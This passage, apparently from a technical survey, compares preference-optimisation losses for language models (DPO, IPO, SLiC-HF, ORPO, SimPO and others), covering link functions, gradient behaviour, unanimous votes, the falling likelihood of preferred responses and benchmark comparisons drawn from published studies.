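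Sampling can change which of the four responses above ranks first. Suppose y2 makes up some share of the sampled responses and the other three split the rest equally. Once y2's share passes about 58%, y1 overtakes y4 under both losses, because y1 now mostly faces y2, which it beats 99% of the time. This happens even though y4 beats every other response by three to one. Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed μ, there are preferences under which one response beats every other but IPO does not rank it first.

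This can't happen if the votes follow an increasing link, because a better response then has a higher win rate against every opponent, and so a higher average whatever the weights. With independent draws and enough votes, the logistic and squared losses therefore both recover the correct order from such votes, including votes that follow the probit link.

The Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings are no longer guaranteed to agree when annotators never compare certain pairs. According to *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* (2024), they can then differ even when the Bradley-Terry model is true. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) reports that they may also differ if some match-ups are more frequent than others.

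In this small case, the loss decides the order. Annotators compare only three pairs: A beats D 99% of the time, B beats C 90% of the time and C beats D 90% of the time. Every loss with a finite minimiser can fit these shares exactly, so the scores follow from the table of minimisers.

| Loss | A's score above D | B's score above D | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 4.60 | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | A |
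| −log Φ(z) | 2.33 | 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56 | B |
| Squared | 0.98 | 0.80 + 0.80 = 1.60 | B |

A is the better response if people's choices follow the logistic link, and B is better if they follow the probit link. More votes on the same three pairs would not show which response is better. Preference datasets for language models are closer to this case than to equal sampling, since they often contain only one pair per prompt and the model has to estimate the remaining comparisons from other prompts.

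### Matching a loss to a choice model

The exponential loss does not rank by average win rate, even when every pair is sampled equally often. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 79% of the time. A's average win rate against the others is 60% and B's is 59.5%, so the logistic and squared losses rank A first, but the exponential loss ranks B first.

The reason lies in a construction that Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO Unchained*, use to pair proper losses with choice models. Start with a proper loss ℓ(q), where q is the predicted probability that the first response wins. The penalty is ℓ(q) if it does and ℓ(1 − q) if it doesn't. Define the score difference as the gap between these two penalties:

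z = ℓ(1 − q) − ℓ(q).

Solving for q gives the matching link. For ℓ(q) = −log q, the gap is the log-odds of q, so the link is logistic and the result is DPO's loss. For ℓ(q) = (1 − q)², the gap is 2q − 1, so the link is linear. With a matched link, the slope of the average loss for a pair is F(z) − η, which makes predicted wins equal observed wins. The exponential loss combines the proper loss √((1 − q)/q) with a logistic link that doesn't match it, so its slope weights some pairs more than others.

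In their main theorem, Zhou and colleagues take any loss shape that falls steadily as z rises and any increasing link, even if the two are unmatched, and construct a strictly proper loss that connects them. They conclude that a developer doesn't need to justify a preference loss by any particular model of human choice. Their framework also lets annotators decline to choose, in which case the two responses' chances of winning add up to less than one.

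The conclusion seems too strong for ordinary preference training, because the theorem fixes the penalty for only one of the two outcomes. Combine the exponential shape with the logistic link F(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The resulting proper loss charges exp(z) when the second response wins but −z when the first one does, and its minimum is indeed at the log-odds. A preference dataset has no fixed first response, so developers apply the same shape whichever response wins. The penalties are then exp(z) and exp(−z), and the minimum moves to half the log-odds. For a loss shape used in this symmetrical way, the balance equation at the start of this section leaves only one possible link:

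F(z) = w(−z)/(w(z) + w(−z)).

The theorem also excludes IPO's loss, because (z − 1)² rises again beyond z = 1. *Principled Foundations for Preference Optimization* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, observes that IPO omits the ends of the matched squared loss. The matched version is a parabola only between −1 and 1, with a straight line to the left and zero to the right. The change makes no difference for a single pair, because 2η − 1 never leaves that range, but it can matter with several pairs. If A always beats B and C, and B always beats C, fitting the full parabola puts A only 0.67 above B, an 83% win rate for a unanimous vote, because a wider gap would push A still further past the target of 1 in its comparison with C.

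### What Bradley-Terry training finds when the model is wrong

A loss recovers probabilities as well as rankings. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) examines these probabilities. For one pair, the expected logistic loss equals a constant plus the KL divergence between the true vote share η and the predicted share F(z). Over a whole dataset, training minimises the average of these divergences, weighted by how often each pair appears. The result is the Bradley-Terry model closest to the votes by this measure, so it depends on which pairs the annotators saw.

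Minimizing the squared loss also gives a closest model, but with a different measure of distance. The expected loss for a pair is a constant plus 4(F(z) − η)², where F is the linear link. Predicting 0.90 when the truth is 0.99 therefore adds as much loss as predicting 0.41 when the truth is 0.50. Under the logistic loss, the first error adds about four times as much as the second. When no scores fit every pair, the logistic loss therefore puts more weight on fitting the lopsided pairs.

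Pukdee and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 items, changing the vote shares so that no Bradley-Terry model could fit them but the closest one stayed the same. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to the target before and after the change. The average error in the predicted vote shares was 2.8 percentage points with the original shares and 6.6 with the changed ones, and most of that extra error would remain with more data. Training can therefore give a reward model stable scores that still produce inaccurate predictions of how often people would agree with them.

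They also identify a way of collecting data that makes the Bradley-Terry model exactly right. If the winner and the loser are independent draws, given the prompt, from two distributions p₊ and p₋, the votes fit the model with the score

r(y) = log(p₊(y)/p₋(y)).

When unfiltered pairs take the winner from a large model and the loser from a small one, every recorded pair is unanimous. Either model could in principle have written either text, however, so the underlying shares need not be 100%. The logistic link is then correct without any theory of human choice. The score it recovers measures how much more likely the large model is than the small one to write a given text, which may not match what a reader would prefer. If developers instead create the winner by editing the loser, the two texts are no longer independent, and Pukdee and colleagues regard strong dependence of this kind as a sign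 that the Bradley-Terry model may not fit.

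## How the gradients behave when score differences are extreme

If training ran for long enough, z would settle at the best value for each vote share. Before then, the gradient weights of different link functions differ most when z is far from zero. In a direct alignment method, where every pair starts at z = 0, a large positive z means training has already moved the model a long way on that pair. A large negative z usually means the vote contradicts what the model has learned from other pairs.

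In the table, F is the logistic function and φ is the normal density, which is the slope of Φ.

| Loss shape | Gradient weight | z = −10 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 − F(z) | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.00005 |
| −log Φ(z) | φ(z)/Φ(z) | 10.1 | 2.4 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 8 × 10⁻²³ |
| Hinge | 1 below z = 1, then 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Squared | 2(1 − z) | 22 | 6 | 2 | −2 | −18 |
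| Exponential | exp(−z) | 22,026 | 7.4 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.00005 |
| Savage | 2F(z)(1 − F(z))² | 0.00009 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.03 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ |

Only comparisons along a row mean much, because multiplying a loss by a constant has roughly the same effect as changing the learning rate.

As in the email example, when the model already orders a pair correctly, the logistic loss keeps widening the gap, the hinge loss stops at z = 1, and the squared loss narrows the gap once z passes 1. The logistic loss soon widens the gap very slowly. If z moved at a speed equal to the weight, it would take 22 units of time to get from 0 to 3 and about 22,000 to get from 0 to 10. The exponential, Savage and probit losses also keep widening the gap ever more slowly, while the truncated quadratic loss stops at z = 1. At z = 10, the squared loss narrows the gap nine times as strongly as it widens it at z = 0. Tang and colleagues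 therefore expect the hinge, squared and truncated quadratic losses to keep the model closer to the reference policy than the others do at the same β.

The losses behave differently on pairs that the model gets badly wrong. The logistic weight levels off at 1, so no single pair can dominate a batch. The squared and probit weights grow in proportion to the error. Under the exponential loss, one pair at z = −10 has as much weight as 22,000 pairs at z = 0, so a single mislabeled pair could outweigh the rest of the batch. The Savage weight peaks at 0.30, near z = −0.7, and then shrinks, so a pair at −10 has almost no effect. This helps when the annotator made the mistake, and several losses designed for wrong labels are based on this idea, but it also means that the loss does almost nothing to correct the model's own mistakes at that extreme.

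### A single vote is always unanimous

Whether a loss has a minimum at a finite score difference matters most when all the votes on a pair agree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues work through a case with two responses, a uniform reference policy and annotators who always prefer y1. The logistic loss has no such minimum here, so DPO's optimum gives y1 a probability of 1 at any regularisation strength τ (the β of DPO). IPO uses average win rates, which are 3/4 for y1 and 1/4 for y2 if a response's comparison with itself counts as half a win. Its optimal log-ratio difference is the gap between these rates divided by τ, or 0.5/τ, so the probability of y1 is F(0.5/τ), where F is the logistic function. This is 0.99 at τ = 0.1, 0.62 at τ = 1 and 0.51 at τ = 10.

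β has no effect on DPO's optimum when votes are unanimous, but one dissenting vote in a hundred is enough to restore its effect. At β = 10, the optimum for a 99% majority gives y1 a probability of 0.61. But many preference datasets contain only one vote per pair, so the recorded share for y1 is always 0% or 100%. If 80% of annotators would prefer y1, that share will be 100% four times out of five and 0% the rest of the time. Even with three votes per pair, all three would agree 52% of the time.

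Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues also trained small policies on three responses with one vote per pair, in which y_a beat y_b and y_c, and y_b beat y_c. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each setting with 10 random seeds. DPO ended up always choosing y_a, whatever the value of τ. IPO stayed near the uniform reference policy when τ was large, and at τ = 1 its exact optimum gives y_a, y_b and y_c probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23%. The Adam optimiser probably helped DPO reach its extreme, because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and so cancels much of the slowdown that occurs as the gradient's weight shrinks.

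A second set of runs is meant to show that DPO removes any response that never wins. The votes listed for these runs can't produce that result. There is one vote for y_a over y_b and one for y_b over y_a, so y_c isn't in the data and neither loss would change its score. The claim is still correct for a response that appears in the data and always loses.

Tang and colleagues repeated the first three-response experiment with all six of their losses at β = 1. The logistic, exponential and Savage losses converged to always choosing the winner, and the other three did not. They add that real preferences are almost never deterministic, so the first three losses should behave reasonably well in practice. This is true of annotators as a population, but the loss is computed only from their recorded votes. The argument therefore depends on the model treating similar pairs alike, so that opposite votes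 on similar pairs have the same effect as disagreement about a single pair.

In *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) examine the opposite extreme, in which no response appears in more than one pair and the model can set each response's probability separately. Under DPO, every z then goes to infinity for any β, because β changes how fast z grows but not its limit. They consider this case fairly realistic, since language models have billions of parameters and datasets have one or a few votes per pair. It seems to describe many passes over a small dataset better than a single pass over a large one, where the model has little chance to memorise individual votes.

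### Why a separate reward model helps

A reward model trained with the logistic loss on the same votes has the same infinite optimum. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is safer because developers regularise the reward model and it underfits, which keeps its scores finite. The KL penalty then works as intended, because a reward difference of 5 becomes a log-ratio difference of 50 at β = 0.1 and of 5 at β = 1. DPO lacks this protection because it doesn't train a separate reward model.

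*The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) shows that if all rewards lie between −R and R, the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference policy. Moving away from the reference can raise the average reward by at most 2R, and a penalty larger than that would outweigh the gain. Developers often clip or normalise rewards, which keeps R small.

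Fisch and colleagues use the same idea without reinforcement learning. They first train a reward model, then train the policy to minimise

(r(y1) − r(y2) − βh)²,

where r is the reward and h is the difference in log-ratios. Every pair now has its own finite target. IPO is the special case in which the reward difference is 1 for every pair.

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) points out that IPO's uniform target amplifies the training signal on pairs where one response is barely better and dampens it where one is much better. It also describes DPO's target as the true reward difference, but this overstates what DPO does when each pair has only one vote. DPO's target is then infinite for every pair, so it contains no more information about the size of the gap than IPO's target of 1. Any information about size has to come from how the model generalises across pairs, or from a separate reward model.

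### Near the reference policy, smooth losses look alike

The differences so far concern large values of z. Near z = 0, Tang and colleagues approximate any smooth loss f by the first terms of its Taylor series:

f(z) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)z + ½f″(0)z².

The linear term widens the gap, since f′(0) is negative. The quadratic term penalises any departure from z = 0. Completing the square turns the right-hand side into a constant plus a multiple of

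(cz − 1)², with c = |f″(0)/f′(0)|.

Since z = βh, this is the squared loss with β replaced by cβ. Every smooth loss with a positive f″(0) therefore acts as a form of IPO at the start of training, and c measures how strongly it regularises for a given β.

| Loss shape | −f′(0) | f″(0) | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Savage | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| −log Φ(z) | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
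| Exponential | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Squared, truncated quadratic | 2 | 2 | 1 |

DPO with β = 0.2 starts out like IPO with β = 0.1. The values of c differ by at most a factor of two, so a developer should see little difference between these losses after retuning β and the learning rate and stopping early. The hinge is linear near zero, so it has no quadratic term and applies no penalty until the score difference reaches the margin.

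The linear approximation to the gradient weight is good for small z but misleading for large z. For the logistic loss, it gives a weight of zero at z = 2, where the actual weight is 0.12. The exponential and squared losses have the same c, but only the squared loss's weight reaches zero at a finite z.

### The penalty covers only the dataset's responses

The quadratic term is similar to the KL penalty but applies to different responses. It averages h² over the pairs in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that the gradient of the KL penalty has the same form as the quadratic term's gradient, except that the pairs come from the model being trained. The KL penalty therefore applies to the responses the model is currently likely to produce, including ones that no annotator has seen.

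Two policies can have the same loss but very different KL divergences from the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy gives y1 and y2 a probability of almost 0.5 each and gives y3, a string of gibberish, 10⁻²⁰. The dataset compares only y1 and y2. One trained policy gives the three responses probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and almost 0, and another gives them 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6. Both make y1 three times as likely as y2, so they have the same z and the same loss under every shape in the table. The KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.13 for the first and 27 for the second.

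Song and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives some response zero probability, DPO and IPO can each return a policy whose KL divergence is infinite, however closely it fits the data. As a remedy, they added to DPO a KL penalty computed on the model's own samples. In tests on summarizing Reddit posts, the measured KL divergence fell from 45 to 27 for a model with 1.4 billion parameters, and from 69 to 49 for one with 2.8 billion.

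The dataset penalty is still somewhat useful, because changing a language model's behaviour on the dataset's responses usually changes its behaviour on similar ones. Tang and colleagues tracked both penalties during summarisation training and found that they rose and fell together as long as β was large and the model stayed near the reference policy. With a small β the correlation was weaker, so the dataset penalty was least reliable for the models that had moved furthest from the reference policy.

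### How the preferred response can become less likely

The loss depends only on the difference between two log-ratios, so it can fall while both responses lose probability. In the student's email example, z reached 3 with log-probabilities of −50 for the apology and −45 for the blunt reply. A policy that gives the same responses −70 and −65 also has z = 3, and therefore the same loss, but it makes the apology e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times less likely than before training, when its log-probability was −60.

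Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, show how one training step produces this. Let g_w and g_l be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the model's parameters. For a small step on a loss that depends only on z,

change in log π(y_w) ≈ C(‖g_w‖² − g_w·g_l)

change in log π(y_l) ≈ C(g_w·g_l − ‖g_l‖²),

where C is the learning rate times β times the gradient weight. The dot product g_w·g_l is large when the parameter changes that make one response more likely also help the other. Take squared lengths of 4 and 9 and a dot product of 5. The preferred response then changes by −C and the rejected one by −4C. The gap grows by 3C, although both have become less likely.

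The shape of the loss affects the gradient only through the weight C. As long as C is positive, replacing the logistic loss with a hinge can change how fast the preferred response's probability falls and when it stops falling, but it can't make that probability rise instead.

Dot products are large when the responses share many tokens (words or word pieces). Yuan and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, to label the sentiment of tweets. When the two responses were the single words "Positive" and "Negative", the preferred response became more likely. When both labels were followed by the same text, the preferred response became less likely, and the drop was larger when that text was longer. Lowering the probability of the shared text after the wrong label also lowers it after the right one.

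The preferred response can also lose probability when the two responses share no ending. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train models on one prompt at a time, with one-token responses. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No" cut the probability of "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. This was mostly harmless, because variants such as "yes" became more likely. But training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never" cut the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 and raised that of "Yes". They argue that training raises the probability of tokens whose vectors in the model's output layer align with the preferred token's vector minus the rejected one's. When the two tokens are close in meaning, the subtraction removes much of what their vectors share, and what is left may point towards something unrelated or opposite.

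The same effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of its own responses. For over 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals. DPO lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4%. They prevented the drop by training only on the 5% of pairs whose responses were least alike, according to a measure based on the model's internal representations.

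A drop in the preferred response's probability isn't always a failure, however. If both recorded responses are mediocre, a good model should move probability to better ones. Song and colleagues describe three responses whose features make the second an exact midpoint between the first and the third. Training on votes for the second over the third then raises the first response's probability most. Starting from one third each, the probabilities might move to 67%, 24% and 9%. The preferred response has become less likely, but if quality also rises steadily from the third response to the first, the model has correctly inferred that the first is best.

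### Which losses limit the fall

A stopping point limits the fall in log-probabilities only indirectly, by ending the gradient that drives it. No function of z alone can specify how likely the preferred response should be, because z stays the same when both log-probabilities fall by the same amount. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found similar falls with IPO, and Yuan and colleagues saw both responses become less likely under a version of IPO that averages log-probabilities over a response's length. The collapse also occurs when developers train full summarisation models.

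A more direct remedy is to add a term that rewards the preferred response's own probability, as the original SLiC-HF does with its supervised loss. In the equations above, this increases the update along g_w and leaves the update along g_l unchanged. Yuan and colleagues found that the preferred response consistently became more likely under four methods with such a term. In the refusal experiment, adding a supervised term also prevented the drop, though removing the most similar pairs raised refusal rates further.

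Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, change the penalty from which DPO derives its score. They start by proving that DPO's loss stays exactly the same if the KL penalty in the original objective covers only the dataset's responses. Under that weaker penalty, the best policy moves probability to whichever unseen response has the highest reward, r_max. For a response y in the dataset, the optimum is

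log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = (r(y) − r_max)/β − 1.

If some unseen response is at least as good as both recorded ones, each recorded response falls to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This condition is easy to meet, since a dataset usually holds only two of the enormous number of possible responses to each prompt. The result proves only that DPO's loss has the same value for this policy as for the intended one, not that training will reach this policy.

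The −1 in the formula arises because t log t, the function behind the KL penalty, has its minimum at t = 1/e, where t is the ratio π(y)/π_ref(y). Pipano and colleagues replace t log t with ½(log t)², which has its minimum at t = 1. Their method, SquaredPO, keeps the logistic link despite its name, but changes the score from β log t to β(log t)/t. Dividing by t makes a response's score fall faster as its probability drops below the reference, which discourages lowering the preferred response's probability. But the new score peaks at t = e, so making the preferred response more than about 2.7 times as likely as under the reference policy lowers its score again.

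Shared parameters can also undermine a bounded loss for reasons unrelated to runaway scores. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) gives an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The reported policies are consistent with a model that has one adjustable parameter, which raises the first response's score by as much as it lowers the second's. With ten comparisons of each pair, DPO and IPO both correctly rank the second response highest. When 50 of the 60 comparisons are between the first and third responses, those comparisons largely determine the parameter, and both methods make the second response the least likely, at 21% under DPO and 30% under IPO.

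## Odds-ratio and length-normalised losses

The losses compared so far mostly apply different functions to the same score, the log-ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference policy's. ORPO, SimPO and the original SLiC-HF compute the score from the trained model's probabilities alone, and ORPO and SimPO also average the log-probability over the tokens in the response.

### ORPO's loss

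When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small language model, on only the preferred responses from a dialogue dataset, the rejected responses also became more likely, at a similar rate. Supervised fine-tuning teaches the general style of a dataset, but its loss has no term that makes rejected responses less likely. ORPO adds one, so that a single stage of training can both teach the style and make rejected responses less likely.

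For a response y of m tokens, define

P(y) = exp((1/m) log π(y)).

This is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. The odds are P/(1 − P), and the score is their logarithm. With P_w for the preferred response and P_l for the other, the loss is

−log P_w − λ log F(z), where z = log[P_w/(1 − P_w)] − log[P_l/(1 − P_l)]

and F is the logistic function. The first term is the supervised loss, and λ sets the weight of the preference term. Hong and colleagues used a λ of 0.1 for Mistral 7B, 0.2 for Llama-2 7B and 0.25 for Phi-2.

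These odds describe how likely a text is under the model, which is different from an annotator's odds of choosing it. The link gives the annotator's odds as the ratio of the two text odds. If P is 0.9 for one response and 0.8 for the other, the text odds are 9 and 4, so the predicted odds of choosing the first are 9 to 4, a probability of 69%. ORPO's preference term is therefore a Bradley-Terry model in which a response's strength is P/(1 − P).

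P also differs from the probability of the whole response. Suppose the apology in the student's email example has 60 tokens and the blunt reply has 20. Their log-probabilities before training were −60 and −25, so the per-token averages are −1 and −1.25, and P is 0.37 for the apology and 0.29 for the blunt reply. The probability that the model writes exactly that apology is exp(−60). Hong and colleagues interpret odds of k as meaning that the model is k times more likely to generate a response than not, but this is literally true only for one-token responses.

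### Where the factor 1/(1 − P) enters

The log-odds are log P − log(1 − P). When log P rises by a small amount, the first part rises by the same amount and the second adds P/(1 − P) times as much, so the slope is 1 + P/(1 − P) = 1/(1 − P). A training step on the preference term therefore moves the model along

λ(1 − F(z)) × [(gradient of log P_w)/(1 − P_w) − (gradient of log P_l)/(1 − P_l)].

The factor 1/(1 − P) increases with P, from 1.05 at P = 0.05 to 10 at P = 0.9, although Hong and colleagues write that it amplifies the gradient when P is low. For a one-token response, for example, the slope of log P with respect to the token's logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability) is 1 − P. This slope shrinks as the token becomes near-certain, and dividing by 1 − P exactly cancels the shrinkage.

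At the published settings, ORPO's supervised term is much stronger than its preference term. If λ is 0.1 and both responses have P = 0.4, the supervised term pushes the preferred response up with weight 1. The preference term adds only 0.08 to that and pushes the rejected response down by the same 0.08. ORPO then amounts to supervised fine-tuning with a slight push against rejected responses, so the preferred response is unlikely to lose probability, which can happen under DPO.

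### When odds differ from probabilities

The log odds ratio equals the log probability ratio plus log[(1 − P_l)/(1 − P_w)]. The second term is negligible when both probabilities are small.

| P_w | P_l | Log probability ratio | Log odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.81 |

The odds matter only because of length-averaging. With whole-response probabilities like exp(−60), 1 − P is indistinguishable from 1, so the odds are redundant. With length-averaging, the odds matter most for predictable text such as boilerplate code. For the email pair, the two measures are 0.25 and 0.37, and a change of scale could account for the difference.

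Odds also have no upper limit, whereas a probability cannot exceed 1. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer the first response, so the logistic loss is minimised at a ratio of 4, and suppose P_l is 0.3. A plain probability ratio of 4 would require a P_w of 1.2, so a loss on that ratio can reach its minimum only if P_l falls below 0.25. The odds ratio reaches 4 if P_w rises to 0.63 while P_l stays at 0.3. This difference is the best argument for using odds, although P_w may never get that high in varied text.

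Hong and colleagues made a similar argument for odds in 2024. They drew 50,000 pairs of numbers uniformly between 0 and 1 and found that the log odds ratios spread more widely than the log probability ratios. They concluded that a loss on probability ratios needs a more extreme contrast to reach the same z, and so suppresses rejected responses too much during supervised training. Part of this difference is only scale, because the standard deviations for uniform draws are 2.57 and 1.41, and multiplying the log probability ratio by 1.8 would equalise them. Their main results compare whole methods, so they can't isolate the effect of using odds. On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges answers against those of GPT-4, Phi-2 scored 6.35% with ORPO and 0.78% with supervised training followed by DPO.

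### SimPO and the original SLiC-HF

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) uses β log P as the score, without odds or a supervised term, and subtracts a fixed margin γ from the difference in scores. The table shows the three methods applied to the email pair before training, with β = 2 for SimPO.

| Method | Score | z for the email pair | Preference loss | Added term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | log[P/(1 − P)] | 0.37 | log(1 + exp(−z)) | supervised loss |
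| SimPO | β log P | 0.50 | log(1 + exp(γ − z)) | none |
| SLiC-HF | log π | −35 | max(0, δ − z) | supervised loss |

Under SLiC-HF's raw log-likelihood, the apology scores 35 points lower, largely because it is longer, and the hinge loss stays positive until the apology leads by δ. Meng and colleagues argue that raw log-likelihoods force a model to inflate the probability of long responses. When they removed length-averaging from SimPO, the model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 21.5% to 11.9%.

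Meng and colleagues also wanted the training score to match the average log-probability that guides generation. In almost half of the training pairs that DPO's score ordered correctly, the rejected response still had the higher average log-probability. SimPO removes this mismatch by design, but it also drops the explicit pull towards a reference policy. Meng and colleagues relied instead on a small learning rate and varied data, and they acknowledge that the model could in principle reach a low loss while its text degenerates.

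### What a fixed margin assumes

SimPO's loss is −log F(z − γ), which shifts the logistic curve right by γ. With γ = 1, two responses with equal scores give the recorded winner a probability of 27%. The other response would get the same probability if it were the recorded winner, so the two probabilities add up to 54%.

Meng and colleagues note that such a margin is known as a home advantage in the Bradley-Terry literature, but the analogy is loose. A home team is known before the match, so its bonus raises its own chances and lowers the other team's by the same amount. SimPO handicaps whichever response won, which is known only after the vote. A true home advantage would be a bonus for the response the annotator reads first.

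The missing 46% makes sense if annotators may declare a tie. Suppose an annotator perceives the score difference z plus logistic noise, and names a winner only when the result is above γ or below −γ. The first response then wins with probability F(z − γ), the second wins with probability F(−z − γ), and the rest are ties. Rao and Kupper proposed this model in 1967. But if a dataset leaves out the ties, a likelihood loss should divide the winner's probability by the probability that the annotator names a winner. SimPO's loss omits this division.

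On ordinary votes without ties, the balance equation used earlier for other losses gives the effect of the margin:

| Share preferring the first response | Best z, γ = 0 | Best z, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 5.59 |

The margin adds about 1 to the gap for a wide majority and nearly doubles it for a narrow one. This moves the logistic loss part of the way towards the hinge but doesn't create a point at which training stops. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) writes out the gradient, in which γ appears inside the logistic weight, F(γ − z). At z = 3, a margin of 1 raises that weight from 0.05 to 0.12, so training continues to widen the gap for longer on pairs that the model already orders correctly.

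As Meng and colleagues increased the margin, the share of held-out pairs ordered correctly rose steadily, but the win rate rose and then fell. Removing the margin lowered the win rate from 21.5% to 16.8% for a Mistral model that had only supervised training on open data, and from 32.1% to 30.9% for the publicly released instruction-tuned version. A fixed margin also applies equally to slight and strong preferences, which developers can avoid by setting margins from graded votes.

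### The methods on equal terms

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026) removed several differences between methods before comparing them in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*. They gave every method a separate supervised stage first, dropped ORPO's supervised term from the second stage, and multiplied its log-odds by a scale β. They then searched over at least six values of β for each method and, in most cases, several learning rates.

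ORPO did much better when supervised training came first and the second stage used only the preference term. With Llama 3.1 8B, this version reached a length-controlled win rate of 24.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 14.8% for one-stage ORPO and 23.4% for DPO. Keeping the supervised term in the second stage lowered the win rate to 13.4%. Tuning β added another 3.5 points in a later set of runs with more supervised data.

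Those later runs used the same two datasets as one experiment by Meng and colleagues, and nearly the same base model (Llama 3.1 8B instead of Llama 3 8B).

| Method | Win rate, Meng and colleagues | Best win rate, Gorbatovski and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.2% | 26.8% |
| IPO | 14.4% | 28.2% |
| SimPO | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| ORPO | 12.2% | 28.3% |

The spread shrinks from ten points to one and a half, with standard errors of about 0.8 points. Meng and colleagues also tuned their baselines, so tuning is only part of the explanation, and ORPO's supervised term is probably another part. The best β for DPO was 0.003, so a log-ratio difference of 100 gives a z of only 0.3. If most pairs stayed in that range, the Taylor expansion near z = 0 predicts the similar results of DPO and IPO.

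SimPO is a closer comparison than DPO for isolating the effect of ORPO's odds, because SimPO, like ORPO, averages over length and has no reference policy. ORPO and SimPO differ by 0.6 points. On mathematics problems with Qwen2.5 14B, ORPO and DPO both averaged 32.8% and SimPO 31.5%. However, ORPO was more sensitive to poor settings. The standard deviation of its AlpacaEval 2 results across its three best configurations was 2.3 points, compared with 0.7 for DPO.

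A larger gap separated these four pairwise losses from four losses that score each response on its own. One of the latter, ASFT, uses ORPO's odds but minimises

−log P_w − log(1 − P_l).

If each response has a coin that lands heads with that response's probability P, ASFT's loss is the negative log-probability that the preferred response's coin lands heads and the other's lands tails. ORPO's preference term is the same quantity conditional on exactly one coin landing heads, so it depends only on the ratio of the two responses' odds, P/(1 − P).

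With Llama 3.1 8B, ASFT reached 20.8% and the other three single-response losses reached about 23.2%. The four pairwise losses averaged 5.1 points higher than the four single-response losses. None of the 70 ways to split the eight methods into two groups of four gave a larger difference between group averages. With a 3-billion-parameter model, the gap was only 0.5 points. On Reddit summaries, seven of the eight methods won more than 90% of comparisons.

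Gorbatovski and colleagues attribute the gap between pairwise and single-response losses to prompts whose responses all score high or all score low. A shift shared by both responses cancels in a pairwise loss, whereas a model trained with a single-response loss uses some of its capacity to remove it. In a toy experiment, they added such shifts to half the prompts and trained networks with one to eight hidden units. The gap was clearest at three units and disappeared in the larger networks, which is consistent with limited capacity being the cause.

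### A collapse under ORPO

Sinha, Garg and colleagues reported a far worse result for ORPO in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (June 2026). They applied six training methods to three instruction-tuned models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using low-rank adapters, which train a small set of added weights. GPT-5.4-mini then graded the models' answers from 1 to 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations.

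| Model | Before training | DPO | SimPO | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6.33 | 6.45 | 6.62 | 2.12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 7.35 | 7.39 | 7.33 | 5.41 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.84 | 4.70 | 4.59 | 4.70 |

They also trained linear classifiers on the model's internal activations to tell preferred from rejected responses. On Llama-3.2-3B, the best classifier's accuracy fell from 84.4% before training to 78.6% after ORPO, and a further analysis suggested that ORPO had weakened features related to the preference. DPO also lowered the accuracy, to 80.3%, but didn't harm the answers, so the drop doesn't by itself explain the collapse.

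The study's design gives little reason to blame the odds ratio. Sinha and colleagues trained ORPO with a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, ten times the rate for DPO and SimPO, and report no search over settings. They also kept ORPO's supervised term while starting from instruction-tuned models, a combination that gave Gorbatovski and colleagues poor results. In the library Sinha and colleagues used, ORPO's setting of 0.1 is λ, the weight on the odds-ratio term, so the supervised term supplied most of the gradient. SmolLM3-3B lost only 0.14 points under the same settings.

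## Losses that allow for annotator mistakes, tested with corrupted labels

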